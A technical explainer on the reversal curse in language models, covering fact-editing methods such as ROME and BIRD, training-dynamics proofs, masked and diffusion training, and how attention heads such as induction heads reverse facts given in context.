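Ŵk = Wk + a(k)(v_new − Wk_s), where a(k) = (k_sᵀC⁻¹k) / (k_sᵀC⁻¹k_s).

The number a(k) measures how well k matches the subject's key, k_s. When k is k_s, a(k) equals 1 and the layer returns v_new. When k is unlike k_s, a(k) is close to 0 and the layer's output barely changes. Suppose an edit changes Daphne Barrington's film. A question that names only the new film contains no token whose key is hers, so a(k) should be small at every position. Even a partial match would not help the model produce her name, because the edit can only add multiples of v_new − Wk_s, a vector that pushes the model toward a film title.

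The matrix M from the earlier example can illustrate this once it has reverse entries too. Daphne Barrington (e₁) is paired with her film (e₃), and a second director (e₂) with his film (e₄):

M = e₃e₁ᵀ + e₄e₂ᵀ + e₁e₃ᵀ + e₂e₄ᵀ.

Suppose an editor wants to credit her with the second film instead. If C is the identity matrix, Λ is e₄ − e₃, and the edited matrix is

M′ = M + (e₄ − e₃)e₁ᵀ = e₄e₁ᵀ + e₄e₂ᵀ + e₁e₃ᵀ + e₂e₄ᵀ.

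M′e₁ is now e₄, so the memory returns the second film for Daphne Barrington. The reverse answers haven't changed. M′e₄ is still e₂, so the memory returns the second director for that film, and M′e₃ is still e₁, so it returns Daphne Barrington for her original film.

### Consequences of an edit

ROME works well on forward queries. Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, in which each edit replaces a true fact with a false one that the model had given a low probability. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% on reworded prompts. On similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, but its score on similar subjects fell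 to 40.4%.

The new fact also affected the text the model generated freely. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These effects all appear with prompts that name Curie and so produce his key. Meng and colleagues state that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so changing it in both directions takes two edits.

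*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) measures this with a benchmark called BAKE. A typical edit makes Paris the capital of England. The reverse question then asks for the capital of England, and the edited model passes if it assigns "Paris" a higher probability than "London". Another version asks whether the capital of England is Paris, and the model should rank "yes" above "no". The researchers removed every case that the unedited model already passed, so the unedited model scores zero on the reverse questions by construction.

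These are the results for Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, on 4,694 edits to relations where the reverse question has one correct answer:

| Editing method | Forward | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.94% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 97.72% | 0.21% | 8.18% |
| ROME | 99.70% | 0.26% | 40.78% |
| MEMIT (similar to ROME, spread over several layers) | 99.85% | 0.14% | 30.10% |
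| Knowledge neurons | 46.57% | 12.70% | 36.67% |
| BIRD | 99.90% | 0.28% | 42.72% |

On average, none of the methods made "Paris" more likely as the answer to the reverse question than it had been before the edit. This suggests that the near-zero scores on the open question were not due only to strong competition from "London". The knowledge-neuron method, which picks out individual neurons and changes their output weights, lowered the probability of the desired answer but lowered that of the original answer more, so its 12.70% score reflects damage to the old fact.

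ROME's score of 40.78% on yes-or-no questions fits the formula, because these questions mention Paris and can therefore trigger the edited key. The test is also lenient, because the right answer is always "yes" and an edit that made the model more inclined to agree with anything would score well too.

Ma and colleagues designed BIRD to fix the reverse failure. It builds on research on word vectors, where subtracting "France" from "Paris" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "England" from "London". BIRD adds terms to ROME's optimisation that push the sum of the subject's and relation's vectors toward the new object's vector, and the sum of the object's and inverse relation's vectors toward the subject's. Further terms push the old object away. The yes-or-no score rose by about two points, but the score on the open question barely improved. The update formula would lead us to expect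 this, because BIRD changes only v_new and the edit still depends on the subject's key.

An edit should also change facts that follow from it, which researchers call its ripple effects. If an edit moves the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should no longer answer "Dublin" when asked which city he studied in. Ma and colleagues collected published scores for GPT-J on such questions. ROME succeeded on 46.49% of questions in a test called portability, which combines the edited fact with one other, and on 18.1% in a separate multi-hop test, where questions may chain more facts together. It scored 2.80% on BAKE's open reverse questions. The tests use different data and scoring, so the sizes of the gaps mean little, but the order fits the formula. An open reverse question never triggers the edited entry, while a question about where Humphrey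 studied names him and can trigger it. Even then, the model must combine the result with another fact.

### Editing a model that can answer in either direction

A GPT-type model predicts each token only from those before it, so its failed reversals might come from reading order rather than storage. Masked diffusion language models don't have this limit, because they learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the visible tokens on both sides. Given "[hidden] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", such a model can use the film to predict the name, as it was trained to do. Reading order therefore doesn't prevent it from giving the reverse answer after an edit.

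That doesn't guarantee that the reverse query reaches the edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that editing methods carried over from GPT-type models changed the answer to the edited prompt but not the reverse answers. The paper traces the reason in LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, by hiding the subject instead of adding noise to it. The first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the position of whichever entity is visible, and the next eight MLP layers use this combined vector to look up the fact. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation, the first attention layer kept 84% of its causal effect. The lookup key therefore depends on the visible entity, the wording, and the direction of the question, so an edit fitted to one sentence covers only one key.

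The researchers then wrote edits that cover more of them. From a single statement, they generated versions with the object hidden, with parts of the relation hidden, and with other text around the sentence. They fitted one value that gave the right answer across all versions. For the reverse direction, they kept the new object visible, hid the subject and fitted a separate value. On BAKE's open reverse questions, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% for another diffusion model, Dream-7B. Published editors for GPT-type models raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

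The method derives separate entries from the same sentence, one keyed on the subject and at least one keyed on the object, so this success is not evidence that a single record works in both directions. Although the model can read a fact in either direction, it could not name the director until something was stored under the film's key.

### Whether tracing finds the layer to edit

If tracing locates where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, their edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in middle layers, which roughly matched the tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the match holds for individual facts.

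They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by the rewrite score,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

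ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. If edits succeed at almost every layer, there is little variation in success for tracing to predict.

Hase and colleagues got a similar result with editing methods other than ROME (MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning) and with four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. Edit success varied more in these experiments. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers copied its conditions by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. The main result also held with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when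 they located facts by setting vectors to zero instead of restoring them.

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it computes an answer, but not where changing the weights would best alter that answer. Tracing did help identify the last token of the subject as important, and edits there work better on average than edits at other tokens. The layer matters less because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

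Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. This is close to the original conjecture by Meng and colleagues, but extends well beyond the middle layers. The two groups cite conflicting evidence on whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that changing the order of layers makes little difference, whereas Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers badly damaged a model. Hase and colleagues therefore consider their own hypothesis surprising, and leave it to others to test.

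### Whether the edited pattern is knowledge

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which are regularities in how words occur together, and that editing changes these patterns without changing anything that deserves to be called knowledge of a fact.

Niu and colleagues draw part of their case from grammar. Other researchers had claimed to trace single facts to two to five neurons by measuring how strongly each neuron influenced the probability of the answer. Niu and colleagues applied the same method to BERT, a model that fills in missing words, using sentences where it had to choose between words such as "that" and "those" to match a noun. One neuron stood out for the singular words and another for the plural ones. Switching off such neurons shifted the probabilities but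 seldom changed which word the model preferred. Since the method finds "knowledge neurons" for a rule of grammar as easily as for a capital city, finding them for a capital city is weak evidence that the model stores facts as such.

They also argue that an edit that changed knowledge would carry over in two ways. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also name Rome when asked for Canada's capital. If the model has learned that a dentist treats toothache, it should accept that a dentist treats tooth pain. They report that ROME fails both tests.

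The lookup account predicts failure on the reversal test, so that failure does not refute it. The grammar results are also compatible with lookup in MLP layers, where Geva, Schuster and colleagues had found some keys that match wording and others that match topics. The same kind of memory could therefore store both grammatical patterns, such as "those horses", and facts, such as the capital of Canada.

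ROME scored 96.4% on the rewordings in CounterFact, but these always keep the subject's exact name, so they don't test whether an edit also applies when the subject is called by a synonym. If early layers gave "toothache" and "tooth pain" nearly the same vector, a(k) would be close to 1 for both, and an edit to one would carry over to the other. The failures that Niu and colleagues report suggest that edits often don't carry over and that the key is tied to a particular wording. That would still be storage, but of a narrower kind than the phrase "stores facts" implies.

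### What remains of the claim that MLP layers store facts

In GPT-type models, the evidence supports a causal role for MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring their output there recovers lost answers, and changing the weights of one such layer can replace an answer. Neither result shows that pretraining stored the original fact in that layer. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that the layer can hold an entry strong enough to determine the answer, but the original may remain intact in other layers, overridden by the edit.

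This weakens editing as a test of whether facts are stored in one direction. The prediction at the start of this section assumed that an edit overwrites the original record. If ROME only overrides it, the reverse answer could stay unchanged because it comes from a two-way record that the edit never touched. ROME's one-way formula also guarantees much of the result. Fine-tuning one layer doesn't use this formula and still scored only 0.21% on BAKE's open reverse questions, so ROME's design can't be the whole explanation. However, the fine-tuning also used only forward prompts.

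BAKE also omits the most informative question about the original record. After an edit that moves Paris to England, it tests the model on the capital of England but not on the capital of France. A stronger test would take a fact that the model can recall in both directions and erase it using only forward prompts, until the model no longer gave the answer to any rewording of the forward query. If the model then lost the reverse answer too, but could still answer questions about similar entities, the two directions would probably share a record. Hase and colleagues erased facts in one experiment, but they measured the effect only on forward prompts.

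## Why next-token training writes a fact in one direction

An editing experiment starts with a trained model, so it reveals little about how training stored the original fact. A single gradient update is more direct evidence because it shows which weights training changes and which it leaves alone. For a small enough model, the calculation takes only a few lines.

### One update to a table of logits

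Suppose a model predicts the next token from the current token alone. Its only parameters are a table of logits Θ, with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. The model turns row x into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(Θ_xy) / Σ_v exp(Θ_xv).

Let the vocabulary be a, b, c and d, where a stands for Daphne Barrington and b for her film. All logits start at zero, so every next token has a probability of 0.25. The model then trains on the sequence "a then b", with the loss −log p(b | a). The derivative of this loss is p(b | a) − 1 = −0.75 for the entry Θ_ab and 0.25 for each of the other three entries in row a. Gradient descent subtracts the derivative times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, Θ_ab rises to 0.75 and the other three entries fall to −0.25, which gives

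p(b | a) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) = e / (e + 3) ≈ 0.475.

The loss contains no entry from row b, so its derivative there is exactly zero and p(a | b) stays at 0.25 at every step. A second step raises p(b | a) to about 0.646, and further steps bring it closer to 1.

Someone inspecting the table could still work backwards, as with the lookup matrix M. If all four tokens are equally likely to come first, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a came before b as 0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.25), or about 0.388. That calculation uses column b, but the model answers the reverse query from row b, where training has written nothing.

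### From the table to a transformer

A real model computes the entries of this table from vectors and weight matrices that many tokens share, so the entries are not independent. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether the asymmetry remains despite this sharing. In their first model, each token has a fixed random vector of d numbers, and the logit of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is now a d-by-d matrix.

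One gradient step on the pair (x, y) adds ηx(y − v̄)ᵀ to Θ, where η is the learning rate and v̄ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The two logits therefore change by

forward: η(xᵀx)((y − v̄)ᵀy), reverse: η(yᵀx)((y − v̄)ᵀx).

The vectors have a length of about 1, so with a large vocabulary both products in the forward change are close to 1. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both products in the reverse change are close to zero. Sharing weights lets the update slightly affect the reverse direction, which can lower the correct answer's logit.

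Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training. Their training set contains many pairs in both orders, such as authors and books, and one pair in a single order. If L is the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing reversal, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t, for any chosen ε between 0 and 1. The vectors must be long enough for that ε, and the initial weights must be small. With ε = 0.01, for example, a training loss that falls to a thousandth of its initial value leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of its own. The result also covers a pretrained starting point, as long as the model initially gives the new pairs probabilities between half and twice those of a random guess.

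The second proof concerns a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer. Each sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. Training starts from zero weights and uses one sentence at a time. To simplify the analysis, the proof combines several weight matrices and assumes that training adjusts the combination directly. Under these assumptions, the probability of every trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of an untrained reversal never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size.

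This transformer resembles the table, because its prediction depends only on the row of a matrix that belongs to the first entity and not on the relation. Seeing other pairs in both orders therefore could not have taught it that one relation is the inverse of another. A deeper model might learn this, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained a 24-layer GPT-2-type transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 missing reversals it did no better than a uniform random guess. Given a single entity, the model produced high logits for every trained direction and logits near zero for the untrained one.

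### Reversed word order and inverse relations

A reverse query can put the entities in the opposite order from the training sentence, use the inverse relation, such as "son" instead of "father", or do both. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. After training on "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" uses the inverse relation but keeps A before B, while "Who is the father of B?" keeps the original relation but puts B before A.

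Researchers trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on paragraphs about invented families. The text stated both the father and the son relation for most families, but only one of the two for 500 test families, always with the same person first. In the best conditions, models correctly answered more than 95% of questions about the missing relation when the names appeared in the same order as in the training text. Accuracy was far lower when the order was reversed.

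Symmetric relations showed the same drop. If A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A, so the model needs no second relation word to reverse the sentence, and a failure can't come from not knowing the inverse. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions.

The high score on inverse questions doesn't prove that the models had learned a general rule. With 2,000 training families, models scored above 95% on these questions but close to zero when the prompt introduced new people and asked for the same inference. They may have answered "B" because B was the person they associated with A, whatever the relation. With more training families, scores on new people rose sharply, and they exceeded 95% for sentence completion. The conclusion about word order doesn't depend on whether the models had learned a rule or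 an association, because either would work equally well in both orders for a symmetric relation. But most of the results come from single training runs on templated sentences, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues didn't test the gap between the two orders in a pretrained model.

### Which tokens training makes the model predict

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the failure partly to the training objective. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, made the argument more general. By the chain rule of probability, there are two ways to write the probability of a two-token text:

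p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₁) = p(x₁ | x₂) p(x₂).

The joint probability of two tokens can be factorized as p(x₁)p(x₂ | x₁) or as p(x₂)p(x₁ | x₂). The two are equal for any true probability distribution, but next-token training adjusts only the first, so the model's own estimate of p(x₁ | x₂) need not agree with it. A text of D tokens has D! factorizations, one for every order in which a model could predict the tokens. Kitouni and colleagues use the term "factorization curse" for when a model gives the same text different probabilities depending on the order in which it predicts the tokens.

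This explains why training on text reversed token by token may not work. The reversed sentence contains the film title backwards, followed by "Barrington Daphne". To answer the reverse query, the model must produce "Daphne" after the title in its normal order. The training text would have to reverse the order of the entities but keep the words within each one in their normal order.

It also explains a weakness of BERT-type models, whose training usually hides a fixed share of tokens, such as 15%. If the choices are independent, both tokens of a two-token name are hidden together only about 2% of the time, so the model can often complete the name from the visible half. Kitouni and colleagues instead draw a new rate between 0 and 1 for each text, which hides both tokens a third of the time on average.

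They tested these objectives on artificial pairs of keys and values, each a short sequence of tokens. The models trained on all the pairs and on some of the questions about them, then answered new questions:

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, plus token-reversed text | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at a varying rate | 100% | 100% |

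Fixed-rate masking removed the difference between the directions but did poorly in both. The methods used different architectures, but the researchers got consistent results when they used the same one for all of them. On a harder task with 10,000 invented biographies, next-token training never recovered a full name from a birth date, while varying-rate masking succeeded 68% of the time. With varying-rate masking, reverse accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy reached 100%.

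A model that answers in both directions could just be swapping the entities, which would be wrong for a relation like "likes". Kitouni and colleagues therefore also trained models on chains in which A points to B and B points to C. The model should answer C when asked what B points to, and A when asked what points to B. Models trained with varying-rate masking got both right every time. Models trained to predict the next token on text with the entities reversed confused the two in 44% of cases, until the researchers marked the reversed text.

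### Weights that answer in every direction

A transformer's weights could still hold the reverse answer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs a single MLP layer that can supply any missing part of a fact. Given the vectors for the source and the relation, it returns the target; given the target and the relation, the source; and given both entities, the relation.

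The layer has three neurons for each possible pair of source and target. For the fact about Daphne Barrington, if "director" is the only relation between her and the film, their keys and values are as follows:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| name + director | film |
| name + film | director |
| film + director | name |

Each neuron squares the match between its key and the input. The token vectors are all perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so a neuron whose key matches both parts of the input has an activation of 2² = 4, and one whose key matches only one part has an activation of 1. Adding up the contributions gives the correct answer a score of 4 and every other token a score of at most 2. This works because each relation in the construction pairs every source with exactly one target.

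The proof shows that one layer is expressive enough to answer questions in every direction, but it does this by storing a separate entry for each kind of question. Huang and colleagues wrote these weights by hand. To make a layer learn them, they propose training it to predict each part of a fact from the other two.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that next-token training can produce some reverse answers without any reversed sentences if the training data includes sentences that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which weights gradient descent reaches.

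Their one-layer transformer computes its token-to-token table as the product of two trainable matrices. Training such a product favours tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and tends to be small when a few shared patterns account for most of the entries. In a simplified case with one director and one film, the table is two-by-two, with columns for the input and rows for the output, and the director comes first in each. Training on the forward fact requires a 1 in the lower left corner. If nothing else is required, the table with the smallest norm has zeros everywhere else, including the upper right corner, where the reverse link would go.

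The identity sentences also require a 1 in both diagonal positions, since they link the director to the director and the film to the film. The table now has three 1s, and only the upper right entry is free. With a 0 there, the table's nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, and with a 1 it is 2. The table with the smaller nuclear norm therefore includes the reverse link, although no training sentence required it.

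The full proof uses many pairs and requires each correct answer to score higher than the others by a margin. It also assumes that the model gives equal attention to the entity and the relation, and that the vector for an inverse relation is the negative of the original relation's vector. Under the same assumptions, training on forward facts alone leaves the correct reverse answer tied with all the other sources.

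Results on a pretrained model were less consistent. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented marriages, and did the same with parents and children. Plain identity sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't produce any reversals. About 60% of the time, the model answered that Bob's wife was Bob, apparently because it had learned to copy the name in the question. Rewording the identity as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeating each forward fact six times raised reverse accuracy to about 50%, compared with zero for training on forward facts alone. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long.

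This counts against the strict view that a model can produce Daphne Barrington's name only after training has made it predict her name from the film's title, because Ma, Huang and colleagues never had the model predict "Alice" from "Bob". However, the model learns from the forward facts that "Alice's husband" refers to Bob. The reworded sentence therefore comes close to teaching the reverse fact under another description, and the model still had to predict "Alice".

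### One record or two

Masked training can restore reversal without such sentences, which raises the question of whether it produces a single record that works in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masked training. In one, a model that sees text on both sides fills in hidden tokens. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and is trained only on its predictions in the complete copy. If "Daphne Barrington" is hidden in the first copy, the model still reads the film title there before it has to predict her name in the complete copy.

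The training data included many facts in both orders, so that the models could learn how to reverse them. The researchers tested the models on other facts, which they had stated only in the forward order. Next-token training scored close to zero on these, and the masked methods did much better:

| Data | Masked, text on both sides | Masked copy, left to right | Source never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
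| Artificial three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't compare the methods fairly on the nonsense and celebrity data, because the first model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the second was Google's Gemma-3, with 4 billion. The last column shows more clearly that seeing text on both sides is not enough, because the models could not reverse facts at all when training hid the relation and the target but never the source. Hiding the source some of the time was nearly enough for the left-to-right model on the artificial facts. The other model worked reliably only when training hid both the source and the target.

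These models had to predict an entity during training before they could give it as an answer, in the forward direction as well as the reverse. In another test, the researchers hid the source and the relation but always left the target visible. The model saw every target throughout training and used it to predict the hidden tokens, but it never produced the right target when asked the forward question.

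Coda-Forno and colleagues also checked whether masked training had only taught the models to associate the two entities. If it had, the models should produce the source whenever the target appeared in a question. After training on the fact that femp are more dangerous than glon, the researchers put the target in the source's place and prompted the models with "glon are more dangerous than". The models never answered "femp", so they were distinguishing the roles of the two entities.

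Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a record shared by both directions of a fact by comparing activity inside the MLP layers just before the model gave its answer. For 20 facts, they measured the angle between the forward and reverse state vectors. The two states remained far apart under both kinds of masked training. In the model with text on both sides, the reverse of a fact was about as distant as an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

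The distance itself is weak evidence for this. The two queries name different entities and have different answers, so the states just before the answer would differ even if the model had used the same record for both in an earlier layer.

The two states might also be far apart but connected by a regular transformation, much as subtracting one word vector from another can capture a relation. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for one by subtracting each reverse state from its forward state, then training a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the probe did no better than chance when the comparison facts were unrelated. In the other model, it mainly failed when the comparison facts shared a source. The researchers acknowledge that the models may still connect the two directions through a nonlinear transformation, since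 the probe can detect only linear patterns.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains reversal by shared storage, which seems at first to conflict with this account. It starts from a gap in the usual explanation. Masked training on the forward sentence teaches a model to predict a hidden name before the film, but that doesn't automatically teach it to predict the name after the film, as the reverse query requires. The table of logits had the same problem, where Bayes' rule gave 0.388 for the name before the film and row b gave 0.25 for the name after it.

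In a one-layer model, the paper writes the film's contribution to the logit of the name as

α × Y(film → name).

Y measures how strongly the film supports the name, and α is the amount of attention that the hidden position gives to the film. Many current models use relative position encodings, which let position affect the amount of attention but not the content retrieved. Y is therefore the same whether the film is to the left or right of the hidden name, so training on one arrangement strengthens an entry that the model can also use for the other.

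The paper proves this for a small gradient step on the part of Y that belongs to the film. Let g be the model's predicted probabilities minus 1 at the correct name. The gradients for the two arrangements have the inner product

α_forward α_reverse (g_forward · g_reverse).

Both versions of g are negative at the correct name and positive at every other token, so every term in g_forward · g_reverse is positive. A small step that lowers the forward loss therefore lowers the reverse loss too. How much the reverse loss falls depends on whether the reversed query still attends to the film. The paper proves that the two attention scores tend to rise and fall together with the most common position encoding, but the proof relies on a statistical assumption that the paper doesn't establish for real models.

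Experiments with one-layer models supported the account. After training only on the forward order, diffusion models gave the correct reverse answer 34% to 56% of the time, while left-to-right models scored zero. Reverse accuracy also depended on the position encoding, as the theory predicts. On ten-token texts, it was 99.8% with an encoding that adds only a distance penalty to attention, 43.1% with the common rotary encoding, and 11.5% with absolute positions, which also change the content that attention retrieves.

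The model shares one entry between two word orders, but it can still store a separate entry for each direction of the fact. The forward query uses Y(name → film), and the reverse query uses Y(film → name). Masked training can write both entries because it sometimes hides the name and sometimes the film. Neither the proof nor the experiments show a single record that answers both queries.

Masked training also leaves many reversals unsolved in larger models. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer the question "A's parent is whom?" Its accuracy depended heavily on how they asked:

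| Question | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | A to B | 92.00% |
| Whose child is A? | A to B | 24.45% |
| Who is B's child? | B to A | 46.73% |
| Whose parent is B? | B to A | 24.92% |

He and colleagues describe these results as a reversal curse, but direction explains only part of the pattern. The model did worse on the second question, which goes from A to B as in training, than on one of the reverse questions. In about 27% of the errors, the model put a name together wrongly from its parts, the problem Kitouni and colleagues had predicted for names of several tokens.

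The wording of the question-answering stage seems to matter as much as the order of the original statements. When the researchers used "B's child is whom?" in that stage, accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose to 94.84%, but accuracy on "Who is A's parent?" fell to 47.85%, even though the first stage had stated every fact in that direction.

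## How attention reads a fact from context

A model can name a film's director from its weights only if training has stored a link from the film to the director. It doesn't need that stored link if the prompt contains the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name and the film title occupy separate positions in the prompt, and attention can match either one and return the other.

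### The reverse query, step by step

An attention head at position t compares that position with every position up to and including t, then adds a weighted average of what it finds to the residual stream. If x_j is the vector at position j, the head adds

Σ_{j≤t} α_tj W_O W_V x_j,

with weights

α_tj = exp(s_tj) / Σ_{i≤t} exp(s_ti), where s_tj = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_j) / √d.

The four matrices are fixed after training. The head compares the query vector W_Q x_t with the key vector W_K x_j at each position j. A close match gives a high score s_tj and a large share α_tj of the attention. W_V x_j is the value that the head retrieves from position j, and W_O converts it into a form that can be added to the residual stream. The query and key vectors have dimension d.

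An attention head computes its keys and values from the prompt, whereas an MLP layer's keys and values are part of its weights. The head can therefore compute keys and values for a sentence that the model has never seen.

The sum stops at position t because GPT-type models have a causal mask, which prevents any position from receiving information from later ones. The film comes after Daphne Barrington's name, so the position of her name can't hold information about the film. The film's position and every later one can hold information about both.

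We can follow the reverse query by treating the name and the film as single tokens with perpendicular vectors a and b. An early head copies the name to the film's position. The head multiplies the copy by a matrix P, which moves it onto other axes to keep it separate from the film's own vector. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues call this remapping in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) and point out that even a random matrix does it well when the vectors have many dimensions. The film's position now holds b + Pa.

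The question then mentions the film again. A later head uses b as its query vector and finds a match at the film's earlier position. If its value matrix acts like Pᵀ, it returns

Pᵀ(b + Pa) = Pᵀb + PᵀPa ≈ 0 + a = a,

which is the vector for Daphne Barrington.

Suppose the prompt also names a second director, a₂, and his film, so that there are four positions to choose from. If the matching position scores 5 and the others score 0, the match receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 98% of the attention, and each of the others receives about 0.7%. The head returns 0.98a + 0.007a₂, so her name easily wins. (This leaves out the film's position in the question, which also matches b. A real head would need some other cue, such as distance, to prefer the earlier mention.)

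The forward query can use the same vector, b + Pa:

| | Forward query | Reverse query |
|---|---|---|
| The question gives | the name | the film |
| The head attends to | the film's position in the statement | the film's position in the statement |
| It matches | the copied name, Pa | the film's own vector, b |
| It returns | the film's own vector, b | the copied name, as a |

The lookup matrix M needed a second entry for every fact it had to reverse. To reverse a fact in context, a head needs weights that act like Pᵀ, but the same weights work for every name, so training only has to produce them once.

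### Induction and anti-induction heads

The heads that carry out the forward lookup are well known. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads in different layers that continue a repeated pattern. If "Daphne Barrington" appears early in a prompt and "Daphne" appears again later, the pair works as follows:

1. A previous-token head copies each token's vector to the next position, so the position of "Barrington" also holds a copy of "Daphne".
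2. At the second "Daphne", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position where the copied vector matches the current token. It finds "Barrington".
3. The induction head returns that position's own token, which makes "Barrington" more likely to come next.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving models random token sequences that repeat. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the score of the token it attends to. The model can't have memorised which random token follows which, so it has to use the prompt to predict the repeated tokens.

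Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, describe the mirror image, an anti-induction head, which returns the token that came before. It can use the same previous-token head:

1. The previous-token head copies "Daphne" to the position of "Barrington", as before.
2. At a second "Barrington", the anti-induction head looks for an earlier position with the same token.
3. It returns the copied vector at that position, which makes "Daphne" more likely.

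The evidence that induction heads matter for learning from prompts is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form suddenly, early in training, in models with more than one layer, at the same time as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided some causal evidence from larger models. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

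Reading a real fact from context takes more than one step to the left or right. Several words separate Daphne Barrington's name from the film title, and the answer to the reverse query must begin with "Daphne", the word furthest from the title. Once the model has produced "Daphne", ordinary induction can supply "Barrington". In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), induction that matches a single token accounted for less than 2% of attention on ordinary prose. Positions after a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as positions after a single-token match, and those after a three-token match drew more still. Heads that respond to longer matches would be less likely to confuse "A Journey Through Time" with another phrase ending in "Time".

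*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes three ways for models to retrieve one of several entities that a prompt links together. A positional mechanism tracks which group an entity belongs to, such as the second of five statements, and returns another member of that group. A lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the entity named in the question. A reflexive mechanism retrieves a pointer to the answer, then follows it to where the answer appears in the prompt.

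A group number should work equally well starting from either entity. Pointers could be particularly useful for the reverse query, because the name comes before the film and only the later position can hold a pointer to the other.

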